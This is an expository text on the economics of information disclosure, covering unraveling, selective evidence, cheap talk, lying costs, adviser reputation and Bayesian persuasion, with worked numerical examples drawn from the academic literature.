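Suppose that no maker knows his product's quality, a test costs 0.05, and the buyer cannot see whether he has run it. If she believed that nobody tested, she would pay 0.5 for a product without a result. A maker could then test in secret, show any result above 0.5 and hide the rest. Half the time he would have a result to show, worth 0.75 on average, and otherwise he would still get 0.5. He would earn 0.625 on average, and the gain of 0.125 would more than cover the cost of the test.

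Every maker has this incentive, so the buyer cannot keep believing that nobody tests. In equilibrium, every maker tests and discloses the result, keeping 0.45 on average after paying for the test. A maker who skipped the test would save 0.05, but the buyer would take his silence to mean that he was hiding the worst result.

Now suppose that the law requires makers to publish any results they have, and that they obey. Silence now proves that a maker has not tested, so he gets 0.5. If he tested, he would have to publish bad results as well as good ones, and he would get 0.5 on average minus the cost of the test. So nobody tests, and the buyer learns nothing, whereas she learns everything when makers are free to hide results.

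The duty to publish does no harm here, since the tests only shifted money among makers. If the buyer could use the results to choose better, she would pay more on average for tested products, and makers might test despite the duty. The duty does more harm when the benefits of testing go to people other than the buyer, such as bystanders whom an unsafe product might injure. A law could avoid the problem by requiring makers to test as well as disclose.

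In Steven Shavell's 1994 model, the cost of information differs among sellers. Only those who can obtain it cheaply do so, so silence stays ambiguous, as in Dye's model, but the fraction of informed sellers now depends on their own choices. If testing were free for three makers in four and prohibitively expensive for the fourth, the price after silence would again be 1/3. Shavell argued that the option to hide bad results can lead sellers to spend too much on information, which is an argument for a duty to disclose.

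### Good news left unsaid

A maker may also keep good news to himself even when he could prove it for free. Harbaugh and To (2017), in *False Modesty*, show how this can happen when the buyer has some information of her own and the certificate is coarse.

Suppose that every maker whose product has a quality of at least 0.4 holds a certificate proving only that. The buyer also hears about the product from a friend, whose report is favourable with a probability equal to the product's quality. If no maker shows a certificate, the buyer estimates quality at 2/3 after a favourable report and 1/3 after an unfavourable one. A maker with quality 0.9 then expects to get 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.63, and a maker with quality 0.4, the lowest with a certificate, expects 0.47.

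If a maker unexpectedly shows a certificate, the buyer may suspect that he is the weakest maker who has one and pay 0.4. If she does, nobody wants to show one. Her suspicion is reasonable because the weakest maker has the least to lose by showing his certificate. At a price of 0.5, for example, he would want to show it, but the maker with quality 0.9 would not, because he can rely on what people say about his product.

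This equilibrium exists when the standard is below 1/2. There is another in which every maker with a certificate shows it, so the meaning of silence depends on what people are used to. If the friend's reports distinguish the best products more sharply, there can also be an equilibrium in which only middling makers show the certificate. In one of Harbaugh and To's examples, makers with quality between 0.4 and 0.87 show it and those above 0.87 don't.

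Tougher or finer standards remove the problem. If the standard is above 1/2, a certificate is worth showing even to the most suspicious buyer. If a second certificate is available for quality of at least 0.6, sellers who have it show it. The buyer then knows that any seller who doesn't show it is below 0.6, which makes the certificate for 0.4 worth showing too.

Harbaugh and To compared this prediction with how economics professors with PhDs used their titles in 26 departments in one US state. At universities with doctoral programmes, 6 of 128 used a title such as "Dr" or "Professor" in their voicemail greeting, compared with 33 of 121 elsewhere. On course syllabi, the figures were 1 of 124 and 29 of 70. This fits the model but is weak evidence for it. Callers to a prestigious department may already assume that everyone there has a doctorate, so they would learn nothing from a title. Departments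 may also have different customs.

### Why the option to hide rewards risk

Being able to hide bad results can also change what a sender does before he has any results. In *Disclosure and Choice*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2018) study a manager who picks a project that investors cannot see. He may later get proof of the outcome, which he can show or hide, and he wants investors' estimate of the outcome to be as high as possible.

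In one example, a manager who wants investors to value his project highly chooses between a safe project that always yields 4 and a risky one that yields 0 or 6 with equal probability, for an average of 3. He gets proof of the result 40% of the time. If investors expected the safe project, they would estimate 4 whenever he showed them nothing. He could then choose the risky project, show a 6 and hide a 0. The investors' estimate would average 5 when he had proof and stay at 4 when he didn't, for an overall average of 4.4. Because that is more than the 4 he would get with the safe project, investors can't keep expecting him to choose it.

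In equilibrium he chooses the risky project, and investors know it. Their estimate after silence falls to 2.25 and their average estimate is 3, so he does worse than if he could commit to the safe project. Secretly switching to the safe project would not help, because he would get 4 when he had proof but 2.25 when he didn't, for an average of 2.95.

Ben-Porath and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. If the manager has some chance of getting proof and no outcome can be below zero, his equilibrium payoff is at least half the average yield of the best available project. The proof is short when he chooses one project for certain. Let m be that project's average yield, s the investors' estimate after silence, and b the average yield of the best project.

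- When he has proof, he gets the larger of the outcome and s. This is at most the outcome plus s, so it averages at most m + s.
- With the best project he would get at least b on average when he had proof. Since he did not choose it, m + s must be at least b.
- Silence is never better than average news, so s is at most m. Therefore 2m is at least b.

Investors' estimates are right on average, so m is also his payoff.

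*Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014), the first draft of the same paper, shows how close the loss can come to half. Suppose a project yields 10 with probability 1/10 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1, and the manager gets proof one time in ten. In one equilibrium, he chooses this project over one that always yields 1.8. As both probabilities shrink towards zero, with the average held at 1, the safe yield he would pass up approaches 2.

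The limit is tighter if he also cares about the true outcome. If that outcome makes up a quarter of his payoff and the investors' estimate makes up the rest, he gets at least three quarters of what the best project would give him.

The incentive reverses if only an opponent can disclose the outcome. For example, an incumbent politician prefers policies that are too cautious if his challenger will publicise a policy's failure but keep quiet about its success. If both may have proof of the outcome, the incumbent takes too much risk when he is more likely than the challenger to have it, and too little when he is less likely. He chooses the best policy when they are equally likely to have it.

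## Choosing which facts to show when there are many

A maker with one test result can only show it or hide it. Most makers have many results, so a buyer who sees a good one also has to ask how many the maker chose it from.

### The best of five tests

Suppose half of all products are good. A good product passes any given test with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.4, and the tests are independent. If a maker has run one test and shows a pass, the probability that his product is good is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67.

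Now suppose he has run five tests and shows one pass. A good product passes at least one of the five with probability 1 − 0.2⁵ = 0.9997, and a bad one with probability 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.922. The buyer's posterior is therefore

0.9997 / (0.9997 + 0.922) = 0.52.

The pass is still genuine, but nearly every maker can now produce one. If a maker has none to show, the probability that his product is good falls to 0.004.

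This depends on his showing only one result. If he can show as many as he likes and the buyer knows he ran five tests, unraveling returns. If he shows three passes, she assumes the other two were failures, and her posterior is 0.47, which is below her prior. It would be 0.89 if he had run only those three tests.

### When the number of tests is secret

Suppose half of all makers run one test and half run five, each can show only one result, and the buyer can't tell how many tests a maker ran. A pass then gives her a posterior of 0.58. If she knew the maker had run only one test, it would be 0.67. She therefore undervalues makers who passed their only test, because she can't tell them from makers who picked a pass out of five results. Similarly, she undervalues uninformed makers because she can't tell them from makers who are hiding bad news.

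If makers may show several results, some will hide good ones. A maker with two passes out of five shows only one, because the second would prove that he had run five tests and the buyer would conclude that the other three had failed. Showing both passes would earn him 0.13, while showing one earns him 0.46. In other models the sender shows all the good evidence and hides all the bad. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, calls this a "sanitization" strategy and notes that it relies on mild assumptions about how evidence is distributed.

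Makers can also choose how many tests to run. Suppose a maker doesn't know his product's quality, each test costs him 0.01, he shows one result, and the price equals the buyer's posterior. If she believed he had run one test, she would pay 0.67 after a pass and 0.25 after a fail. A second test, run in secret, would raise his chance of having a pass to show from 0.6 to 0.8, which is worth 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.08 to him, well above the test's cost of 0.01.

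She therefore can't keep believing that he runs one test, and the same reasoning rules out two, three and four. If she expects five, a sixth test would raise his chance of a pass only from 0.961 to 0.977. That is worth 0.008, less than the 0.01 the test costs, so he stops. In equilibrium he runs five tests and she pays 0.52 for a pass. Prices average 0.5 however many tests makers run, so each maker spends 0.05 on testing when he could have earned the same average price by spending 0.01. All of them would gain if they could prove they had tested only once.

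### Limiting what the maker may choose from

A regulator could name a test in advance and require the maker to show its result. In *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, Fishman and Hagerty (1990) consider an informed party who can disclose only some of his information. They show that under certain circumstances, rules that restrict his choice of what to disclose make disclosure more informative and lead to better decisions.

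The five-test example shows why the circumstances matter. The table compares two buyers. Both gain 1 from a good product, but one loses 1 from a bad product and the other loses 1/4. The last two columns show how much the information raises each buyer's expected payoff.

| Tests he may choose from | Posterior after a pass | Posterior after no pass | Worth to buyer who loses 1 | Worth to buyer who loses 1/4 |
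|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.160 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.104 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.004 | 0.039 | 0.010 |

The first buyer does best when the maker can't choose which test to show. The second would buy even after one failed test, so a fixed test never changes her decision. She would decline only after stronger bad news, which she gets when a maker with several tests to choose from can't show a single pass.

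### When a selected sample is more informative

The highest result on a pass/fail test is a pass, for good and bad products alike, and picking the best of five results gives nearly all of them a pass. This may not happen with scores that have no upper limit.

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a random observation with the highest of k observations. In the simplest case, each observation is the true quality plus a random error. Picking the highest inflates the observation, but an evaluator who knows k can subtract the average inflation. How useful the observation is to her then depends on whether the remaining errors are more or less spread out than those of a random observation.

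Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 1. If they follow a normal distribution, the best of five scores is too high by 1.16 on average, but its standard deviation is only 0.67, so the evaluator learns more from it than from a random score. If errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, the standard deviation of the best of five rises to 1.21, so she learns less from it than from a random score. The Gumbel distribution lies between these two, and selection shifts its scores upward by a fixed amount without changing their spread.

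In general, whether more selection helps the evaluator depends on F(e), the probability that an error is at most e. With a single observation, more selection helps her if −log F is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of −log F curves downwards, and harms her if −log F is log-convex. This result holds for any problem in which the best action rises with quality.

With many draws, the best score can reveal quality exactly. For instance, if errors lie between −1 and 1, the highest of a thousand scores will be very close to the true quality plus 1. Di Tillio and colleagues show that this also happens in the limit with normal errors, but not with exponential ones.

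One application is to exams. Candidates for teaching posts in France draw two subjects and choose which to present, and whether this improves the exam depends on how performance varies between subjects. Another application is to clinical trials in which a researcher steers the healthiest patients into the treatment group. This selection can still leave a reader better informed if the treatment helps everyone equally and the reader knows how patients' outcomes vary and allows for the selection. A reader who mistakes the best of five normally distributed scores for a random one will overestimate quality by 1.16 standard deviations on average.

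The evaluator may prefer not to see everything. Suppose that reading results takes her time, the sender can easily run many tests, and test errors are normally distributed. If she will read whatever he sends, unraveling leads him to send every result, and she has to read them all. If she insists on one result, he runs many tests to find a high score, and she learns nearly as much from that score as she could hope to learn. The sender's incentive to test in secret helps her here, though it made a pass almost worthless in the five-test example.

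### Skepticism and the evidence a sender is thought to hold

A buyer who expects five tests discounts a pass more than a buyer who expects only one test. Rappoport makes this idea precise for evidence of any complexity, such as a prosecutor's mix of witnesses and DNA results. He assumes that the sender always wants a higher action and can imitate any sender who holds only part of his evidence. When there are several equilibria, he selects the one best for the receiver.

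Let f and g be two beliefs that a receiver might have about what the sender holds. Belief f has *more evidence* than g if

f(t) / f(t′) ≥ g(t) / g(t′)

whenever a sender with evidence t could pass for one with t′ by withholding something. Rappoport proves that a receiver with belief f then never treats any sender better than a receiver with belief g would, whatever her preferences. The converse also holds when both beliefs allow for the same possibilities: if f is worse for every sender whatever the receiver's preferences, it must have more evidence in this sense. The earlier result that silence earns a lower price when more makers know their quality is a special case.

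A buyer who expects firms to have more evidence on average may still place a higher value on a silent firm. Suppose a firm has no report, one report or two, with equal probability. Firms with no report are worth 0.5. Firms with one report abandoned a study halfway and are worth 0.1, while those with two finished it and are worth 0.9. Firms with one report hide it, so a buyer values a silent firm at 0.3. If half of the firms with one report had finished their study instead, the buyer would expect more reports but would value a silent firm at about 0.37, because a smaller share of silent firms would be hiding a report.

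The theorem implies that a sender always prefers the receiver to think he has less evidence. A prosecutor, for example, should prefer jurors who don't expect much forensic work. Rappoport cites a 2009 finding by Shelton, Kim and Barak that jurors who know more about forensics are less likely to convict on the same evidence. The theorem can explain this, although such jurors may also be better at spotting weaknesses in the evidence. A sender who chooses strategically also gains if receivers think that more senders are honest and show everything, because receivers are then less suspicious of an incomplete disclosure.

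### Announcing in advance how evidence will count

So far the receiver has decided how to respond after seeing the evidence. She could instead promise beforehand to reward people who show unfavourable evidence, but *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) identifies a large class of cases in which she gains nothing by doing so.

In their example, a dean wants to pay each professor what he is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter can show that a journal accepted their paper and are worth 90, and a quarter can show a rejection and are worth 30. If the dean makes no promise about pay in advance, professors with an acceptance show it and get 90. Those with a rejection hide it, so everyone who shows nothing gets 50, the average value of that group.

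To make professors reveal rejections, the dean would have to pay at least as much for a rejection as for silence. But professors with rejections are worth less than those with no evidence, so paying them more than that group would move at least one of the two salaries further from the right level. The best she can do is pay both groups 50, which she would have paid anyway.

The general result needs four assumptions:

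- Each sender can show everything he has, or anything that someone with part of his evidence could show.
- All senders want as high a reward as possible, whatever their evidence.
- For any belief the receiver holds, there is one best reward, and her payoff falls steadily as the reward moves away from it in either direction.
- Senders lean towards the truth. They show everything if hiding would gain them nothing, and there is a tiny chance that they show everything regardless.

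Commitment can help if the second assumption fails. Suppose half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60, while the other half have a rejection and are worth 30. Those with a rejection want a salary as close as possible to 50, because higher pay brings unwelcome duties. Without commitment, nobody reveals a rejection, and the dean pays everyone 45, which is 15 away from what each professor is worth. If she commits to paying 30 for a rejection and 70 for silence, professors with rejections end up 20 away from their ideal salary either way, so they are willing to reveal them. She then overpays half the professors by 10 and pays the rest exactly what they are worth. She needs the commitment because once a professor stays silent, she knows he is worth 60 and would prefer to pay him that.

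The fourth assumption rules out equilibria based on excessive suspicion. Suppose a few professors have both an acceptance and a rejection. The dean might assume that anyone who shows an acceptance is hiding a rejection, and pay so little for acceptances that nobody shows one. A dean who could commit would avoid this by announcing a fair salary for acceptances.

Hart and colleagues apply the theorem to the right to silence and conclude that courts should be free to draw adverse inferences from a defendant's refusal to provide information. The theorem supports this only as a way to reach accurate verdicts. A ban on such inferences may have other purposes, such as protecting suspects from pressure to talk.

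The first assumption fails when the sender has room for only some of his evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) studies a speaker who knows two facts that bear on his request and a listener who can check at most one of them. According to Hart and colleagues, that paper and a 2006 sequel show that when the listener can only accept or refuse, the best rule she could announce and commit to leads to the same outcome as some equilibrium without commitment. Other equilibria may be worse for her, so announcing the rule can still help her reach the good one. The result can fail when she has more than two possible responses, although Sher showed in 2011 that it still holds if her payoffs are concave.

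For example, suppose the two facts are scores, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the listener wants to accept if they add up to at least 1. If she checks one at random, she should accept when it is at least 1/2, and she will be wrong a quarter of the time. If instead the speaker chooses which score she checks, and she accepts when it is at least t, she wrongly accepts with probability (1 − t)² and wrongly refuses with probability (2t − 1)²/2. The total is smallest at t = 2/3, where she is wrong a sixth of the time.

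She does not need to announce this rule. If the speaker shows his higher score x, his other score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and x. For x of at least 1/2, the probability that the two scores add up to at least 1 is (2x − 1)/x, which reaches 1/2 when x is 2/3.

### Facts chosen for each buyer

The two scores could also be how a particular buyer would rate two features of a product. A ski resort that knows who is looking at its advertisement can show family activities to parents and parties to younger skiers. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2022), in *Persuasion Through Selective Disclosure*, compare this targeting with advertising that shows everyone a feature chosen at random.

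Suppose the product is worth the sum of the two scores to the buyer, and she buys if she expects that sum to be more than she could get elsewhere. When the seller shows a feature with score x, she expects the other score to be 1/2 if he chose the feature at random, and x/2 if he chose the one she likes better.

| What she could get elsewhere | Chance she buys: random | Chance she buys: tailored | Her average gain: random | Her average gain: tailored |
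|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% | 0.125 | 0.148 |
| 0.6 | 90% | 84% | 0.405 | 0.432 |

The buyer gains from tailoring in both cases because she learns more about the total from the better feature. The seller gains only when the buyer's alternative is good. When it is poor, she would usually buy anyway, and tailoring mainly helps her to recognise products she won't like. Hoffmann and colleagues find the same pattern for a broad set of distributions.

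The seller tailors even when it lowers his sales, because the buyer can't see whether he has looked up her tastes. If she expected a random feature, she would add 1/2 to whatever score he showed, and he would gain by secretly picking the higher-scoring one. If a privacy law requires her consent before he collects data, he can commit to not tailoring by not asking for it. In the second row, this would raise his sales from 84% to 90% and lower her gain from 0.432 to 0.405.

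These results assume the buyer knows that the seller chooses which feature to show. A naive buyer who thinks the feature was picked at random buys too often, but she also turns down fewer products she would have liked. With the scores used here, the two effects cancel, and she does as well as she would with a random feature. With other distributions of scores, she can gain or lose. If a monopolist can use what he knows about a buyer to set a personal price, he can take the benefit of her better information, and Hoffmann and colleagues find that regulation is then desirable.

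## Cheap talk: claims that cannot be checked

A certificate is informative because only some makers can show it, whereas any maker can say that his product is safe. If one claim made the buyer in the safe-product example more likely to buy than another, every maker would make that claim. So all the claims that makers use must lead to the same chance of a sale, and that chance is zero. If it were positive, the buyer's posterior would be at least 1/2 after every claim, but her posteriors must average to her prior of 1/3.

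Claims could still move her belief a little, say to 0.2 or 0.4, but never far enough to make her buy. She misses out on the safe products, and their makers lose sales they could have made if they could prove their products were safe.

Cheap talk fails here because makers of safe and unsafe products want the same thing from the receiver. It can work if what the sender wants depends on what he knows.

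### A budget request

Suppose a finance director must set a project's budget. The department head knows how much the project needs, which is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and $1 million. The director wants to give the project exactly what it needs, but the department head wants it to get b more than that. With all amounts in millions of dollars, if the project needs t and gets a, the director's loss is (a − t)² and the department head's is (a − t − b)². The director knows b, which economists call the department head's *bias*. This is the standard example of the model in Crawford and Sobel (1982), *Strategic Information Transmission*.

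Let b be 0.08, or $80,000. He would overstate the need by $80,000 if she believed whatever he told her, and by $160,000 if she subtracted $80,000 from every request. No other code would get him to reveal the exact need either, because if she could work it out from his words, he would use the words for a need $80,000 higher.

He can still tell her roughly how much he needs. Suppose his messages divide the range into intervals, and she sets the budget at the middle of the interval he names. A head whose need t lies on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between naming the lower and the upper one. If he preferred one of them, so would heads just across the boundary, and they would switch. Let the lower interval have length l and the upper one length m. The two budgets are then t − l/2 and t + m/2, and his ideal budget must lie halfway between them:

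t + b = t + (m − l)/4, so m = l + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length l, the lengths add up to Nl + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since l must be positive, 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1, which limits how large N can be. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, set out this derivation as a benchmark for testing language models.

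When the sender's bias b is 0.08, 2N(N − 1)b is 0.96 for N = 3 intervals and 1.92 for N = 4. This value must be below 1, so the sender can send at most three different messages. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.96)/3 ≈ 0.013, and the others have lengths 0.333 and 0.653.

| What he says he needs | What he actually needs | Budget she sets |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | Less than $13,000 | $7,000 |
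| A moderate amount | $13,000 to $347,000 | $180,000 |
| A lot | More than $347,000 | $673,000 |

A head who needs $300,000 would like to get $380,000. If he says "a moderate amount", he gets $200,000 less than he wants, and if he says "a lot", he gets $293,000 more than he wants, so he truthfully says "a moderate amount". He is honest because the messages are so vague that even the smallest exaggeration would get him far too much. If the funder also offered a message meaning "$350,000 to $450,000" and paid $400,000 for it, he would use it despite needing only $300,000, and she could no longer take it literally.

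Low requests are more precise than high ones. A head gains little by understating his need, so she can take a low request almost at face value.

### What his bias costs them both

The next table shows the largest number of messages for several biases. Her typical error is the square root of her average squared error.

| His bias | Most messages possible | Her typical error |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 7 | $57,000 |
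| $40,000 | 4 | $115,000 |
| $80,000 | 3 | $162,000 |
| $120,000 | 2 | $188,000 |
| $250,000 or more | 1 | $289,000 |

Even a small bias can cause a large error. When the sender wants a budget only $10,000 too large, the receiver typically misses the right budget by $57,000. Crawford and Sobel prove that equilibria divide the range into intervals under much more general assumptions. They also prove that, under further conditions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences get closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found and corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and confirmed the theorem.

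The vagueness hurts him too. At a bias of 0.08, his average loss is 0.033, compared with 0.006 if she always knew the exact need. He would therefore commit to telling the truth if he could do so before learning the need, but once he had learned it he would want to exaggerate.

She could avoid the problem by letting him set the budget. He would overspend by $80,000 every time, which is less than her typical error of $162,000. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that in this example she is better off delegating whenever she could learn anything from cheap talk. She might also consult several advisers with different interests.

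An unreliable messenger can help. Suppose a head's bias is $275,000, which makes ordinary talk useless. He can send a letter asking for a large budget, but half of all letters go missing. In one equilibrium, heads who need more than $250,000 write. She sets a budget of $625,000 if a letter arrives and $425,000 if none does, because many of the heads she doesn't hear from did write. A head who needs $250,000 wants $525,000, which is halfway between the two budgets, so he is indifferent about writing. If letters always arrived, she would give only $125,000 without one, and some heads who needed less than $250,000 would start writing too. *Noisy talk* shows that in the uniform and quadratic case, a small amount of noise can raise welfare at almost every level of bias.

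### Ignoring everything is also an equilibrium

Suppose the head picks his words at random. The director is right to ignore them, so he has no reason to choose them more carefully. Game theorists call this a *babbling* equilibrium, and it exists in every cheap-talk game, even when both sides want exactly the same thing. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows it because the director is not ignoring any proof, as a buyer who ignored a certificate would be. As Morris (2001) puts it in *Political Correctness*, the logic of equilibrium does not guarantee that costless messages mean anything.

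With a bias of $80,000, there are equilibria with one, two and three messages. Going from one message to two cuts her typical error from $289,000 to $165,000, but a third message cuts it only to $162,000.

Crawford and Sobel show that, under conditions that hold in this example, before the sender learns the state both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most messages. This is a reason to expect that equilibrium, but the sender may prefer a different one once he knows the need. A head who needs $400,000 wants $480,000. He would get $673,000 in the three-message equilibrium and $500,000 if the receiver ignored all messages, so he would prefer to have them ignored.

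In 2008, Ying Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed another way to choose among equilibria. They reject an equilibrium if the sender with the lowest state would rather reveal that state. In the budget example, a head who needs nothing wants $80,000, so revealing the truth would leave him $80,000 short. Babbling gives him $420,000 too much and the two-message equilibrium gives him $90,000 too much, so he would rather reveal the truth in both cases. Only the three-message equilibrium passes, because it leaves him $73,000 short.

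Their test has some support from models in which lying carries a small penalty, as in Kartik (2004), *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*. Chen, Kartik and Sobel showed that as the penalty shrinks to zero, equilibria of a certain kind can approach only cheap-talk equilibria that pass the test. But this result doesn't explain how two people who have never dealt with each other would come to agree on what "a moderate amount" means.

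### Senders who want the same thing in every state

A salesman wants his commission however good the product is. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, study senders like him, whose preferences do not depend on the state. Every message such a sender uses must leave him equally well off, or he would always send the one that was best for him. A salesman with one product therefore has nothing useful to say about it, but a salesman with two can usefully compare them.

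Suppose a seller has two products, and the value of each to a buyer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The value of what she could get elsewhere, which only she knows, is distributed the same way, so the chance that she buys equals the value she expects. Without advice, she expects 1/2 from either product. If the seller names the better one, she expects 2/3 from it, whichever it is. He has no reason to lie, and his chance of a sale rises from 50% to 67%. *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh 2008) shows that an expert whose motives are known can credibly make such comparisons. The seller still can't credibly tell her how good the better product is, because he would always say it was excellent.

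Now suppose product B pays the salesman 10% more commission than product A does. If the buyer trusted his recommendation completely, he would always recommend B. In equilibrium, he recommends B unless A is better by at least 0.1. The buyer therefore expects A to be worth 0.70 when he recommends it, but B to be worth only 0.64 when he recommends B. She is less likely to buy when he recommends B, but he earns more if she does, so the two recommendations pay him equally on average. In Lipnowski and Ravid's terms, he gains credibility by degrading self-serving information.

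This works only if she knows about the commission. If she thinks he earns the same from either product, he will recommend B every time, and she will expect B to be worth 2/3 when it is worth 1/2 on average.

A broker who earns a fee on every trade is in a similar position, because he gains equally whether a client buys or sells. Lipnowski and Ravid find an equilibrium in which he tells the client only whether to hold more or less than a cutoff amount. The cutoff doesn't depend on his fee, so a client who pays a lower fee gets the same information.

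Their leading example is a think tank that advises a lawmaker on two reforms. One is good and the other bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker is willing to pass a reform only if she is at least 3/4 sure that it is good. The think tank gets 2 if she passes the second reform, 1 if she passes the first and 0 if she passes neither. In equilibrium, it always recommends the second reform when that reform is good, and does so a third of the time when it is bad. After this recommendation, she is exactly 3/4 sure that the second reform is good, and she passes it half the time. The think tank therefore gets 1 on average from either recommendation, compared with 0 if it said nothing.

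The equilibrium is inefficient. She is indifferent after a recommendation of the second reform, so she could pass it every time without being worse off, and the think tank would gain. But then the think tank would never recommend the first. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) proves that with a sender of this kind, a cheap-talk outcome is efficient only if the sender is certain to get its favourite action. If the think tank could commit to its rule in advance, she could safely pass the second reform every time it was recommended, and the think tank's average payoff would rise from 1 to 5/3.

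### When lying has a cost

The models so far assume that lying does not in itself make the sender worse off. In practice an auditor may catch him, falsifying accounts takes work, and many people dislike lying. These deterrents require words to have an agreed meaning. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024), following Sobel, notes that cheap-talk models lack such a meaning for words.

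In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik adds such a cost to the budget example. A head who needs t and claims to need x loses an extra k(x − t)². Suppose his bias is $300,000, which is too large for cheap talk to work, and k is 0.3. In the kind of equilibrium Kartik studies, heads who need less than about $242,000 each make a different claim, so the director learns exactly what they need, even though all but one who needs nothing exaggerate. For example, a head who needs $107,000 asks for $500,000, and the director gives him $107,000. Everyone who needs more than $242,000 asks for the full $1 million and gets $621,000.

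The exaggeration misleads nobody, but a head wouldn't gain by stopping. If he honestly asked for $107,000, she would conclude that he needed about $5,500. Heads with low needs therefore bear the cost of lying and gain nothing by it. Kartik compares this with the inflated recommendations that brokerage analysts give to firms that do business with their employer.

Heads with high needs can't all separate themselves in this way, because they run out of larger numbers to claim. Some of them send the same message as each other however large k is, but claims get closer to the truth as k rises. In these equilibria, she learns something from talk whenever b is below k + 1/4, whereas with cheap talk b must be below 1/4. Lying costs may also explain why people in experiments reveal more than cheap-talk models predict. They also weaken the case for delegation. Kartik's calculations indicate that once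 k is at least 1/4, she does better to listen to the head than to let him set the budget, whatever his bias.

A sender who thinks the receiver may be naive behaves much as if he were penalized for lying, because a receiver who takes a wild exaggeration at face value could respond more strongly than he wants.

### Why an honest adviser may lie to protect his reputation

A sender who lies can also lose his credibility. In 1985 Sobel studied an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy of the person he advises. An enemy sometimes tells the truth to build trust, which he later exploits. Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque extended the model in 1992 to advisers who can be honestly mistaken. Sobel, Bénabou and Laroque all assumed that a friend always tells the truth, and Morris asked whether he would.

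Suppose a minister asks an adviser whether a new drug works. The drug has a 1/2 chance of working, and the adviser's evidence is right three times in four. Half of all advisers share the minister's goals. The other half secretly work for the manufacturer and want her to buy as much as possible, so they always say that the drug works. The minister later finds out whether the drug worked, and she will need advice on another drug.

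If the well-meaning advisers report their evidence truthfully, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an adviser is one of them:

| What he says | What happens | Probability that he means well |
|---|---|---|
| The drug works | It works | 0.43 |
| The drug works | It fails | 0.20 |
| The drug does not work | Either | 1 |

When an adviser correctly says that the drug works, his reputation falls from 0.50 to 0.43, because the manufacturer's advisers say so more often than the well-meaning ones do. If he then recommends the next drug, the minister will be only 57% sure that it works, whereas she would be 75% sure if he had wrongly said that the first drug didn't work.

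A well-meaning adviser who wants her to listen next time therefore has a reason to condemn a drug he thinks works. In this example, if the manufacturer's advisers care equally about both decisions, honesty stops being an equilibrium once the next decision matters to well-meaning advisers about 12 times as much as the current one.

If well-meaning advisers avoid recommending drugs, recommendations come mostly from the manufacturer's advisers, and the minister discounts them more. An honest recommendation then does less good, so well-meaning advisers have even less reason to make one. Morris proves that if the future matters enough, the minister learns nothing from the current advice. His example is a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism.

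The minister still gains from tracking an adviser's record. She learns whom to trust, and the manufacturer's advisers may sometimes admit that a drug doesn't work in order to protect their reputations. Morris finds that these gains can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice. When they are smaller, the minister would do better to consult a new adviser each time, who doesn't know what the last one said and whose record nobody will keep.

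Whether suspected bias discourages honest advice depends on the direction of the bias. In Sobel's model, an enemy wants the minister to do the opposite of what is right, so he favours no particular message, and a friend can tell the truth without looking like an enemy. It also helps if the minister can check the evidence afterwards, because she can then punish false reports rather than unwelcome ones. An adviser's dislike of lying helps too, because it discourages him from making a false report even when he expects her to ignore it.

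## Bayesian persuasion: choosing the test in advance

Suppose a prosecutor wants a judge to convict every defendant, guilty or not. If he could only tell her whom he believed to be guilty, he would accuse everyone and she would learn nothing. But suppose he must choose an investigation before he knows what it will find, and then report the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that he can get her to convict twice as many people as are guilty, even though she knows exactly what he is doing.

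### The prosecutor and the judge

In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and neither the prosecutor nor the judge knows which. The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and these choices determine how often the investigation points to guilt for guilty defendants and for innocent ones.

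Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation is always accurate, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Of 1,000 defendants, it implicates all 300 who are guilty and 3/7 × 700 = 300 who are innocent. An implicated defendant is guilty with probability 0.5, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts all 600, or 60% of defendants.

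He cannot do better, because an accusation persuades her only if at least half of the people accused are guilty, and only 300 people are guilty. If the investigation accused 301 innocent people, she would acquit everyone. The result hardly depends on how she breaks ties, since he could choose an investigation that accuses 290 innocent people and get 590 convictions.

The prosecutor might check only whether the defendant was in the neighbourhood on the night of the crime. This test implicates every guilty defendant, but often innocent ones too.

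The maker in the safe-product example can use the same method. If his lenient test passed half the unsafe products instead of a quarter, a product that passed would be safe with probability 1/2, and he would sell 200 of every 300 products instead of 150.

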